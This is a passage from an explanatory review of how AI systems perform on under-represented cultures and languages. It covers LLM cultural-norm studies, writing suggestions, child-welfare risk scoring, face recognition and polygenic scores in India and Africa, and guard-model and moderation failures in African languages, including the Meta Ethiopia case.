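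The study is strong evidence that models understate cultural differences, but much weaker evidence that this affects poor countries most. Errors were larger in less developed societies, but most or all of this pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how much its ratings varied. When they measured how much of each society's departure from the world average the models reproduced, Western societies did no better than African ones.

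When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, came closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. Depending on the model, between 3 and 23 other societies had survey answers closer to these default ratings than Americans' answers were.

Asking in local languages helped only modestly. In 16 societies, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in spread. When the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four languages, the answers varied more, but the extra differences matched the survey better in only two of the models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the differences between the two countries' answers, whether asked in English or in Arabic.

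The survey did not use representative samples. On average, 70% of a society's respondents were students, and the average age was 28. This could matter if a model was describing the whole population, but asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. The survey's results on belief in God and two other values also agreed fairly well with those of representative surveys, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. Some averages are based on very few people, but leaving out the smallest groups hardly changed the results.

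All four models have since been replaced, and two ran without extended reasoning. Newer models may do better, especially if they reason about a society before choosing a number.

### Encyclopaedic facts and everyday facts

Models also know less about popular culture than about subjects that encyclopaedias cover. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 models with downloadable weights on multiple-choice questions from a French quiz site. The largest set had 8,640 questions in French on 288 topics. The models did best on subjects such as history and geography and worst on music, films, celebrities and news. On those four, 18 of the 30 models scored below 50%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

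A fact's popularity among people is a poor guide to whether a model will get it right. All 30 models correctly gave the diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four could name what appears on a pin worn by the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, a hugely popular series of books and films.

Five French speakers also answered questions on the models' six easiest and six hardest topics. On the hardest topics, the speakers did gradually worse as the questions got harder, but the models scored close to chance even on the beginners' questions. The comparison is small, but it suggests that the models lacked any knowledge of these topics.

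The models scored higher on questions about Africa than on those about Europe. Many of the African questions were about ancient Egypt and famous cities, while the European ones included French cheeses, Belgian beers and forgotten comedians. A high score on Africa here means that a model knows what French quiz writers ask about Africa, and the results could be very different with a quiz written in Addis Ababa.

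The study used only six European languages, so it didn't test models on popular culture in Amharic or Bengali. But if models do poorly on films and music in French, which has plenty of text online, they probably do even worse on popular culture in languages with little online text.

### English and local accounts of the same subject

The sources a model learned from can also affect which facts it gives about a well-known event. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models to write about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded prompts for each. The topics included historical events and public figures from 12 countries, such as the Gwangju uprising in South Korea. Another model split the answers into 70 million claims, and software grouped those that meant the same thing.

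For eight countries, the researchers then used GPT-4 and software that compares meanings across languages to match the claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For each language, they kept only the claims that matched articles in that language and measured how varied those claims were.

In five of the eight countries, the claims that matched English Wikipedia were significantly more varied than those that matched the local edition. The other three showed no significant difference. If the Korean article on an uprising contains details that the English one lacks, a model that had learned equally from both should reproduce details from both. The gap suggests that details available only in the local language are often missing from what models write.

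This evidence is indirect. The researchers wrote all their prompts in English, so the models might have given more local details if asked in Korean or Hindi. A longer English article would also contain more claims to match, and the software may miss more matches across languages than within a single language.

The comparison also leaves out the places where the loss could be greatest. It covers only countries whose main language has one of the 20 most active Wikipedias, which rules out Ethiopia. The researchers dropped Saudi Arabia because the Arabic articles on its topics had too little content. Every topic had a reasonably developed English article, so the study omits events that English Wikipedia barely covers.

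### Writing with AI suggestions

A model's cultural defaults can influence even people who know the culture well. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each participant wrote four short texts in English, three about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly selected participants in each country saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept or ignore them.

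The researchers used software to score how similar the texts were in meaning and style. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. This is a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect.

The researchers compared each group's assisted writing with the other group's unassisted writing to see which group had moved towards the other. Suggestions moved the Indian texts towards the Americans' natural style with an effect size of 0.22, and the American texts towards the Indians' natural style with an effect size of 0.12. Some of the convergence was therefore a general effect of everyone using the same model, but the Indian texts moved further towards the American style than the reverse.

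The suggestions changed more than the choice of subject. A simple classifier could tell whether an Indian or an American had written a text 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% of the time with them. For the emails alone, which hardly mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, since the number of errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

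Indian participants writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi. Essays written with suggestions described the festival more generically, with sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Descriptions of biryani lost details such as the regional style and the side dishes and gained phrases such as "rich flavors".

There is less evidence that the suggestions changed what people liked. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but the share of Indians who chose it barely rose, from 3 of 24 to 5 of 36. Three Indian participants with suggestions and none without chose sushi as their favourite food, but this could easily be chance.

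The study's effect sizes are more informative than its very low p-values, because the statistical tests treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent although they came from only 118 people. Suggested text also made up 53% of the Indian participants' writing, compared with 42% of the Americans', so part of the difference may come from heavier use. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the heavier use itself results from cultural differences in trust and from suggestions that suit Indian writers less well.

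### Could knowledge narrow over time?

Later models may learn from text that people publish with a model's help. Agarwal and colleagues warn that Western-style suggestions could become training data this way and reinforce the bias. Wright and colleagues use the term "knowledge collapse" for the broader fear that people will get most of their information through models that pass on an ever smaller range of ideas. Faulty machine translations on the web already end up in training data.

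In a calculation with invented numbers, mentions of worship nearly disappear from texts about Diwali only if people copy the proportions they read. Suppose 20% of these texts mention worship at first, and each model mentions it half as often as the texts it learned from. Half of all new texts come from models, and each new model learns only from the latest texts. If people keep mentioning worship in 20% of their own texts, the overall share falls to 15% after one round and settles at about 13%. If people start copying the proportions they read, it falls to 8% after three rounds and about 1% after ten.

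Knowledge would therefore narrow in both cases, but it would collapse only if people's own writing changed too. The experiment with Indian writers doesn't show whether that would happen, because nobody tested how they wrote after the suggestions stopped. People also learn about Diwali from their families, which should slow the loss of knowledge. A historical event that few living people remember may not have that protection.

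Some evidence also suggests that models are becoming more varied. Wright and colleagues measured the variety of claims with the same formula as the Vendi score for pictures, but replaced the eigenvalues with each distinct claim's share of all the claims. Four equally common claims score 4, but if one makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the score is only 1.2.

Scores generally rose from one generation to the next in three of the four model families tested, with Alibaba's Qwen as the exception. GPT-5 had the highest average of any model, at 2,621, but the web pages that Google returned for the same topics scored 3,110. A person who switches from search results to a chatbot may therefore still see a narrower range of claims.

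Letting the models consult web pages before answering raised their scores by about 70% on average. Topics from the United States were among those that gained most, probably because the researchers searched from there and found more varied pages about the country. Search can add missing knowledge to an answer, but only if someone has published it and the search engine finds it. This benefit could shrink if text written by models fills the web.

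The rise in diversity over time depends on how diversity is measured. When the researchers instead compared the similarity of whole answers, as earlier work did, most of the rise disappeared. They argue that this method is too crude, because it gives a similarity of 0.94 to two sentences that are identical except that one says Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the other says he is not. But their own measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so a model that invents more facts would look more diverse.

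The improvement is a good reason to doubt that models must become narrower with each generation. It is weaker evidence that local knowledge is surviving, because a model could make many more claims about Korean history and still take nearly all of them from English sources.

### Missing data or later training?

A model may give a narrow answer because it never learned anything else, or because later training taught it to prefer one kind. In post-training, developers often reward the answers human raters like best. If most raters prefer a clear, neutral and slightly American style, the model may learn to use that style everywhere. Wright and colleagues cite a study by Murthy, Ullman and Hu, which found that this kind of training reduces the range of concepts in models' answers.

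Missing data is the more likely explanation for Sri Lanka, where GPT-4.1 did badly in both Tamil and English. It also fits the trivia results, since a preference for one style is unlikely to make a model fail beginners' multiple-choice questions about a singer. In a preliminary test, two of the smaller models improved when Mosolova and Seddah let them search the web, which suggests that they lacked the facts or couldn't recall them.

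The suggestion of Christmas needs a different explanation. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the writer typed something that pointed to India, so it had learned at least something about Indian culture. Either pretraining or post-training could have made Western answers its default. A model trained to predict English web text will probably continue "My favorite festival is" with Christmas because so many English-speaking writers celebrate it. More Indian data might change this only slowly, whereas an app could give the model its user's location immediately.

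In the norms study, prompts in local languages drew out some knowledge that the English prompts had missed. Large gaps remained, and Eriksson and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models lacked the information or failed to turn it into accurate ratings.

Developers could separate the two causes by asking one model the same questions before and after post-training. Wright and colleagues tested models only after post-training. If a model gave varied accounts of Diwali before post-training but mostly repeated lights and sweets afterward, post-training would be the cause. If both versions gave the same few details, the developers would need to look at the pretraining data.

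## What happens when a system judges people unlike those it was trained on?

A Nigerian can usually tell when a chatbot describes a Lagos wedding wrongly. A risk score or a face match is much harder to check, and the person it concerns may never hear of it. One common cause of errors in risk scoring and face matching is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on.

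### Why an unfamiliar case still gets a confident score

Many Caribbean homes have flat concrete roofs, which withstand hurricanes. According to PLACE's *AI Has a Geography Problem*, models trained largely on North American aerial photographs have sometimes labelled these homes as parking lots. PLACE gives no figures, and it has an interest in the problem because it collects aerial imagery for governments, but its example is useful for seeing how the mistake arises.

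A classifier gives each possible label a raw score and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a label = e^(score of that label) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

Suppose a system gives a picture of a flat roof a score of 4 for "parking lot", 1 for "house" and 0 for "field". The probability of "parking lot" is 94%, which means only that the grey rectangle in the picture fits that label much better than the other two. There is no label for "unlike anything in the training pictures", and the probabilities have to add up to 100% whatever the picture shows. Developers can add a separate check that sends unusual cases to a person, but ordinary training doesn't produce one.

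Distribution shift can also occur when the same data means something different for a new group. If a child has no entry in the hospital records, a citizen's child has probably not been to hospital, but a migrant child may have been to one that was unable to link the visit to an identity number.

Giving a small group's examples extra weight can help only if the training data contains some. The usual tests won't show how a model performs on a missing group, because developers normally test it on cases set aside from the same collection, which lack that group too.

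### A child-welfare model in Latin America

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe a national system that scores 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country. Their organisation, Eticas, audited the system in 2019 and 2020 for the ministry responsible for family policy. The ministry never released the report, and the findings first appeared in July 2026.

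The model combines 280 variables from seven government sources, including the census, school records and criminal records. Every month it produces priority lists for childhood offices in pilot municipalities and suggests an alert for children in the top 5% of estimated risk.

The developers neither trained nor tested the system on 16- and 17-year-olds or on children without information about their parents, but it still scores these children. Nobody knows how accurate those scores are, because every published or internal accuracy figure comes from other children.

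Among the children tested in the audit, high-risk predictions became much more common with age. A formula that adds points for age will probably add more for a 17-year-old, even if the authorities rarely intervene so close to adulthood. The model also uses 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. Having information about the mother made a high-risk prediction about twice as likely, while having information about the father was associated with fewer such predictions. Missing information about a parent could therefore raise or lower a child's score.

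Migrant children were probably under-recorded, since many lack a national identity number. Children with national citizenship were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to receive a high-risk prediction. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think migrant children were plausibly at greater risk. They may be right, but the ratio alone isn't enough to tell, because a child could score low due to thin records, fewer interventions or less danger.

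A more basic problem affects every child. The system's operators describe its output as a child's risk of vulnerability, but the model predicts whether the child will enter a protection programme that separates them from their family. The developers considered five outcomes and chose this one because the model predicted it best. Many children in serious danger never enter such a programme, because places run out, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never learns of the case. The training data labels these children the same way as children to whom nothing happened.

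### How a score of 0.94 can sit beside a detection rate of 73%

The model's headline score was an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.94, which a caseworker could easily misread as "94% accurate". AUC measures ranking. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who entered a separation programme than to one who didn't, so guessing would achieve 0.5.

About 3 in every 1,000 children entered a separation programme. In a group of 100,000, that would be 300 children. The auditors found that the model detected 73% of these cases at the threshold for alerts. If that threshold marked the top 5%, the results would look like this:

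| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered a separation programme | 219 | 81 | 300 |
| Did not enter one | 4,781 | 94,919 | 99,700 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The model misses 81 of the 300 children, and only about 4% of its alerts concern a child who entered a programme. This is compatible with an AUC of 0.94, which means that a separated child ranks, on average, above 94% of the other 99,700 children and below about 6,000 of them. Most of the 300 rank higher than that, but the ones the model misses lower the average.

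The rarity of separation does not by itself inflate the 0.94, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that it does. That figure is an AUC, which always compares one child who was separated with one who was not, and it is high if most of the children who were not separated are easy to rule out. Rarity does explain why so few alerts are correct. Caseworkers need the detection rate, as the auditors advise, because a child without an alert may still be in danger.

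### Why removing indigenous status did not remove the disparity

The developers deliberately excluded indigenous status from the model, but indigenous children still received higher predicted risk than other children, at 1.0 against 0.78 on the audit's relative scale. The remaining variables carried much of the same information. For instance, predicted risk rose as parents' education and municipal income fell, and both may differ between indigenous and other families.

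An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a model issues alerts for 10% of children in poor municipalities and 4% elsewhere, without knowing who is indigenous. If half of indigenous children and a fifth of other children live in poor municipalities, the alert rates are

Indigenous children: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 4% = 7.0%

Other children: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.2%

Past decisions can have a similar effect. Children with a relative who had been through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to receive a high-risk prediction. If the agency once watched indigenous families more closely, the model could predict high risk for more of their children as a result.

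A difference in alert rates does not prove error, since indigenous children may really have entered the programme more often. To check for error, an auditor would have to compare missed cases and false alarms in each group, which requires knowing who is indigenous. Eticas therefore recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Eticas is reporting its own work and outsiders can't consult the original report. Before the audit, Eticas had publicly warned that the system would act as a poverty detector. It also earns money from audits and argues that funders should require more of them. But the omission of two groups from the training data is a fact that depends little on the auditor's views. Eticas assumes that the system is still running and doesn't know whether anyone adopted its recommendations.

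### Face recognition on Indian faces

Audits of commercial face software largely follow *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. The study tested how well systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ guessed a person's gender from a photograph. According to Unbias the News' *No facing away*, overall accuracy was 87.9% to 93.7%, but it was 11.8 to 19.2 percentage points lower for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones.

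Jain and Parsheera (2021), in *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya*, applied the approach to India. They collected 32,184 photographs of election candidates, with each candidate's recorded age and gender, and ran them through tools from Microsoft, Amazon, Face++ and the Indian company FaceX. Every tool misclassified women's gender more often than men's. Face++ had the highest error rate for women, at 14.68%. In a summary of the study, Parsheera and Jain (2023) describe this as much higher than earlier audits had found for the same tool on women of other nationalities. The tools also got between 14.3% and 42.2% of ages wrong, even when estimates within ten years of the recorded age counted as correct.

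Microsoft's tool failed to detect 3.17% of the faces, or about a thousand people. FaceX did about as badly, so having an Indian developer did not guarantee better results on Indian faces.

Picture quality can affect a system's accuracy as much as who is in the picture. *Two-Face* (2021) tested three commercial systems on a set of Indian portraits. On the original photographs, Amazon's accuracy in classifying gender differed between men and women by less than four percentage points. After the researchers added noise resembling newsprint, the gap grew to 58 points, with lower accuracy for men.

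These audits tested guesses about gender and age. Police mostly use face recognition to decide whether two pictures show the same person, and the most dangerous error in that task is matching two different people. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested a commercial system that forensic laboratories use and seven open ones. The table shows how often the systems falsely matched different people of the same group in three collections of real photographs. A value of 1 is the median group's rate in the first column and the average rate in the other two.

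| Group | Commercial system, FairFace | Six open systems, BFW | Six open systems, RFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 2.5 | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| East Asian or Asian | 1.2 | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| Black or African | 1.0 | 0.72 | 1.63 |
| White | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

White faces had by far the fewest false matches in every collection, but the group with the most false matches differed between collections. If the commercial system made one false match per 1,000 comparisons for the typical group, it would make 2.5 for Indian faces and 0.3 for White faces.

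In court, an expert may convert the software's score into a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 should mean that the score is 1,000 times as probable if the pictures show one person as if they show two. Geradts applied one conversion formula to everybody and compared the results with those from formulas fitted to each group. On the BFW pictures, relative to the average group, the common formula overstated the evidence by a factor of about 2.4 for Indian faces and understated it by a factor of about 3.5 for White faces. On RFW's better pictures, both errors were only about 1.3-fold. An Indian defendant could therefore face overstated evidence even if the formula was accurate for the mixed population.

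The newer systems were more accurate overall but no fairer. Geradts also tested nearly 5,000 artificial faces and found negligible differences between groups on passport-style photographs but large ones on simulated security footage. The real photographs are better evidence of the gap's size, because the image generator made people in some groups look unusually alike.

Geradts compared finished systems, so these results don't establish that missing training data caused the differences. A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence of a cause. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024) built a set of faces centred on the Global South and gave a recognition model a small number of extra examples. In one setting, this cut the gap in accuracy between men and women from 50% to 1.5%. Training data was evidently a large part of the problem there, though this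 was the best single result and may not be typical.

### Genetic scores outside Europe

A polygenic score estimates a person's inherited tendency towards a disease or trait. Researchers compare the DNA of many people, estimate how strongly each genetic variant is associated with the trait, and add up the results:

score = Σ (weight of a variant × number of copies a person has)

A polygenic index predicts a trait from how many copies (0, 1 or 2) a person has of each of many genetic variants, so it can be calculated for anyone, whatever their ancestry. But fewer than 14% of the participants in the underlying studies are of non-European ancestry, according to *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*. The paper cites an analysis of 17 traits in which scores based on European data lost about 37% of their predictive accuracy for people of South Asian ancestry,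 50% for East Asian ancestry and 78% for African ancestry. If a score explained 10% of the variation in a trait among Europeans, a 78% loss would leave 2.2%.

The same genetic marker can predict risk less well in one population than in another. Many variants in a polygenic score have no effect themselves but serve as markers for a harmful variant nearby, because people tend to inherit the two together. How often they do depends on a population's history. Suppose 90% of Europeans with a certain marker also carry the harmful variant, but only 40% of people with the marker in a West African population do. A weight estimated from the Europeans would then be far too large for the West African population. *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction* gives this weaker link, together with differences in how common the variants are, as a main reason for the loss of accuracy.

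The gap can look smaller when measured by AUC. *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* cites a 2024 study of scores for heart and circulatory disease in which the AUC was 0.77 for White Europeans, 0.74 for South Asians and 0.66 for people of African ancestry. The South Asian result is close to the European one, so "non-European" is too broad a category for predicting how well a score will work.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge the simple account more seriously in *Three Open Questions in Polygenic Score Portability*. They used the UK Biobank, a large British health database, to measure how genetically different each person was from the people in the original study. This distance poorly predicted how accurate a polygenic score would be for an individual, and measures of social and economic position explained the variation in accuracy about as well as genetic distance did.

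The pattern also depended on the trait. For several traits related to immunity, accuracy fell almost to zero at moderate genetic distances. For type 2 diabetes, the share of high-risk predictions that were correct stayed about the same as distance increased, while the share of actual cases the score detected rose. Wang and colleagues show that an average is a poor guide to how accurate a score will be for any one patient, though the large average losses in accuracy for people of African ancestry still stand.

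How well a genetic score predicts seems to depend on whose data it was built from. *Driving Global Health equity and precision medicine through African genomic data* reports that scores built from African data predicted blood fats in other sub-Saharan Africans better than European-derived scores did, even though the African-derived scores used fewer variants. It also reports that a European-derived score could not predict prostate cancer in African men.

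### Household objects and buildings

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (de Vries and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known test of object recognition in poor homes. It tested six recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday items in homes around the world, each labelled with the household's income. All six were substantially better at recognising items from richer homes. Some items, such as dish soap, looked different. Others appeared in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. The gap persisted in the newer models that Pouget and colleagues trained for their caption experiment.

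Some of these mistakes depend on how researchers label the pictures. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabels Dollar Street's 38,479 images, which come from households in 63 countries with monthly incomes of about $27 to $19,671. One picture labelled "bed" shows a straw mat, so a model that answers "straw mat" would be marked wrong even though it named the object correctly. The new labels therefore record both the object's usual name and what it is used for, in this case sleeping.

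Governments and aid agencies also use image recognition to plan services, where mistakes could do more harm than misidentifying a toothbrush. One project that Eticas assessed identifies buildings in Uganda to estimate energy demand and choose sites for off-grid electricity. If such a model overlooked certain kinds of homes, planners could underestimate how many people needed power. PLACE makes a similar point about assessing damage after disasters in Malawi. Both risks are plausible, but neither source documents a household that was harmed.

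### From errors to injuries

To show that missing data harmed someone, a study would have to link the gap in the data to the system's error, the error to a decision, and the decision to what happened to the person. Most of the research documents the error but not what followed. For example, a less accurate genetic score harms a patient only if a doctor relies on it.

Even an audit that uses real outcomes may not show whether a system's errors harmed people. Eticas examined 2,874 hospital records from Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns staff when a patient may be deteriorating. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were correct for 67.9% of men but only 39.3% of women, and it missed a disproportionate number of cases among these women. The audit compared predictions with what happened to the patients, but it did not establish whether missed warnings led to worse care, and nurses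 may have noticed the danger anyway.

In a recent case in Delhi, an official decision could follow from a facial recognition error. Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reports that police told India's Supreme Court their software had identified 2,873 people with criminal records at a protest site between 20 and 26 July 2026. Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) found that at least 25 of them were already in jail. Only 205 people's records had been checked, according to Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, so at least 12% of those checked were false matches. The rate for all 2,873 could be higher or lower, because prison records reveal only some false matches and the 205 may not be typical. The court allowed the government to proceed against the people the software had picked out.

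Nothing published about the case connects the errors to training data. Blurred footage, a lenient threshold or the number of comparisons could also have caused them. Checking 10,000 protesters against 100,000 stored faces takes a billion comparisons, so a system that made a false match only once in a million would still produce a thousand false matches.

Journalists have done more than most researchers to trace what happens to people after a system judges them. Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?*, an investigation with the Indian news site The Wire, found arrests based solely on face recognition. Police arrested one man, whom the reporters call Ali, in March 2020, and he spent more than four and a half years in custody before a court granted him bail. His case shows how much can depend on a match, but not whether better training data would have spared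 him.

Audits of deployed systems are rare in poorer countries, and the information needed to trace injuries is rarer still. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that developers have no incentive to collect data on what happens to people after a system scores them, and that the agencies using the systems often lack the means to do so. The people most likely to be missing from the training data can also be the hardest to track. If a migrant child has no identity number, a child protection agency may be unable to link the child's score to a later hospital visit or court case.

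## Do content moderation and safety filters work in low-resource languages?

Social media companies use software to decide which posts to remove, and AI companies use similar software to check what their chatbots write. Both learn from examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, and low-resource languages have few of these. Speakers of a language can therefore have weak protection against threats and abuse even when there are plenty of posts online in that language.

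### How software finds harmful posts

The simplest moderation tools search for banned words or copies of known images. Companies also use moderation classifiers, which are programs trained on posts that people have labelled according to the platform's rules. A classifier gives each new post a score for how likely it is to break a rule. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) describes how Facebook uses such scores to look for terrorist content. Human moderators check the posts with the highest scores first, and the system can remove or hide a post automatically if the score is high enough.

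A classifier fails when it leaves harmful posts up and when it removes harmless ones. The company can reduce either error by moving the cut-off score, but this increases the other. Suppose people write 100,000 posts in a language and 1,000 of them are hateful. With invented error rates, the results might look like this:

| Classifier | Hateful posts removed | Hateful posts left up | Harmless posts removed |
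|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 900 | 100 | 990 |
| Poorly trained, low cut-off | 900 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Poorly trained, high cut-off | 400 | 600 | 990 |

Changing the cut-off can't make the poorly trained classifier as good as the better-trained one. It needs better training examples, including slang, local insults and harmless posts that look suspicious to an outsider.

AI companies face the same trade-off with guard models, which check whether a chatbot's answer in a conversation is acceptable. Some guard models have fixed categories of harm, such as violence or hate. Others accept new written rules with each conversation, so a hospital and a bank can use the same model with different rules. Developers also train the chatbots themselves to refuse harmful requests, but these refusals can be less reliable in some languages.

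### Testing guard models in ten African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on conversations about African subjects. It started with questions likely to draw out harmful answers, written for a Google-led project by 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts from six African countries. One question concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks.

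OpenAI's GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for a chatbot. Two other models then wrote one conversation in which the chatbot followed the rules and another in which it broke at least one. Google Translate translated the rules and conversations into African languages, and another program scored the translations. The researchers discarded a test item if its rules or its conversation scored below 70%, a threshold they set after four native speakers each checked 20 examples.

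The team kept 2,307 of 3,572 test items, including all 435 in Swahili but only 98 of 388 in Igbo. It had to drop Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, because almost none of its Tumbuka translations were usable.

The table shows each guard model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Guard model | All in English | African conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
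|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The guard models' average score falls from 71 in English to 52 when everything is in an African language. That is lower than a filter would score by flagging every conversation. About half the conversations break a rule, so such a filter would catch all the violations, be right half the time and score about 67. Four of the eight guard models clearly beat 67 in English, but only DynaGuard and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard did so in African languages.

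Models such as NeMoGuard score low in English partly because the test doesn't suit them. NeMoGuard has fixed categories of harm, so it may miss a chatbot that breaks a specific rule about medical advice. Its drop from 37 in English to 1 in African languages, where it detected almost nothing, is more informative because the conversations and rules had the same meaning in both cases.

Larger models were not always safer. When everything was translated, the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 26 points lower than the 20-billion version. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that its safety training fitted it too closely to English. It did much better when the rules stayed in English, which a company could easily arrange, but DynaGuard did worse with English rules. General-purpose models held up better than most of the guard models. DeepSeek-3.1, the largest of the seven tested,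 scored 98.4 in English and 80.6 with everything translated.

Among the models with results broken down by language, the error rate with everything translated was 24% in Swahili, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja, the main language of Malawi. None of the models had been trained on African-language examples of rules and conversations, so missing data is a plausible cause of the fall.

Faulty translation is another possible cause. Native speakers checked examples in only four of the ten languages, and even a perfect filter could not correctly apply a rule that had lost its meaning in translation. But discarding the worst translations may have made the test too easy, since sentences that Google Translate handles well are probably easier for guard models too. The test also contains no real conversations, and an American model wrote its rules. Only models that anyone can download were tested, so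 the filters inside the leading commercial chatbots may perform better.

### Which languages have enough material for a safety test

In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tried to establish which African languages have enough resources for a proper safety test. They ranked languages by the amount of text online, the number of speakers, whether the countries where they are spoken have a national AI policy, and how well models handle ordinary tasks such as translation. The task scores come from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 and Llama 4, all several generations old. Despite its title, the report does not measure whether any model is safe. The Tumbuka translations failed before the researchers could test any guard models in that language.

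The report classifies 15 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Yoruba, as fully ready, 10 as mostly ready and 33 as "emerging". The rest of Africa's more than 2,000 languages first need basic support, such as a standard set of translated sentences for measuring how well models perform.

A language can be ready for testing and still be poorly protected. Nyanja is in the top group, yet it had the highest error rate in *UbuntuGuard*. Tumbuka is in the second group, although its translations were unusable. Azime and colleagues point out that developers often build safety data by machine translation, so dangers can go undetected in languages that translate badly.

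Tigrinya, the language of Tigray in northern Ethiopia, is only in the emerging group. When the researchers gave GPT-4o prompts in Tigrinya, it often failed or answered in another language, usually English.

### Hateful posts and the war in Ethiopia

In autumn 2021, during the war in Tigray, Facebook posts identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in the Ethiopian city of Bahir Dar, as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party fighting the government. Commenters called him a "snake". On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from his university and shot him dead. Gathimba (2026) tells Meareg's story in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, an opinion piece critical of Meta, Facebook's owner.

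His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. He brought the case with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, and Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International adviser who says that false accusations on Facebook have made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia. According to *Kenya* (2024) by Amnesty International, an interested party in the case, the petitioners' main claim is that Facebook's recommendation system promoted hateful and dangerous posts during the war. They also accuse Meta of failing to remove such posts and of treating users in Africa worse than users elsewhere, according to the ruling in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025).

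Meta argued that Kenya's constitution did not apply to harm non-Kenyans suffered abroad, and that Facebook's terms of service require users to sue in the United States. Sama, a contractor, moderated posts for Meta in Nairobi until March 2023.

On 3 April 2025, the High Court of Kenya ruled that it could hear the case. Global Freedom of Expression (2025), a Columbia University project that summarises court decisions, reports that the judge asked for a bench of at least three judges. That bench would decide, among other things, whether a platform is liable when its AI systems amplify harmful posts, and whether those systems discriminate between regions. Meta then asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International USA. The next hearing, on 12 November 2026, was to cover Meta's objections to new evidence. The day before that hearing, when Gathimba wrote, the court had not yet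 considered whether Meta was responsible for any harm.

The allegations go beyond missing training data. A recommendation system that favours posts likely to attract comments could spread incitement in any language, including English. Gathimba writes that Facebook preferred milder measures to removing posts because removals would have hurt its user engagement metric. A weak classifier also can't explain why a post stays up after someone who reads the language has reported it. Local organisations that reported posts to Facebook told journalists that the company was complacent, and one said that Facebook staff had replied that they were not "arbiters of truth".

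Facebook also had an early warning. Nearly a year before the war, the UN's expert on freedom of expression, David Kaye, urged social media companies to give Ethiopian groups a quick way to report dangerous posts.

Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, cite the Myanmar genocide as another case in which moderation failures led to violence. They mention it only as background to their research in other countries, so the paper adds little evidence about the role training data played.

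### When harmless posts disappear

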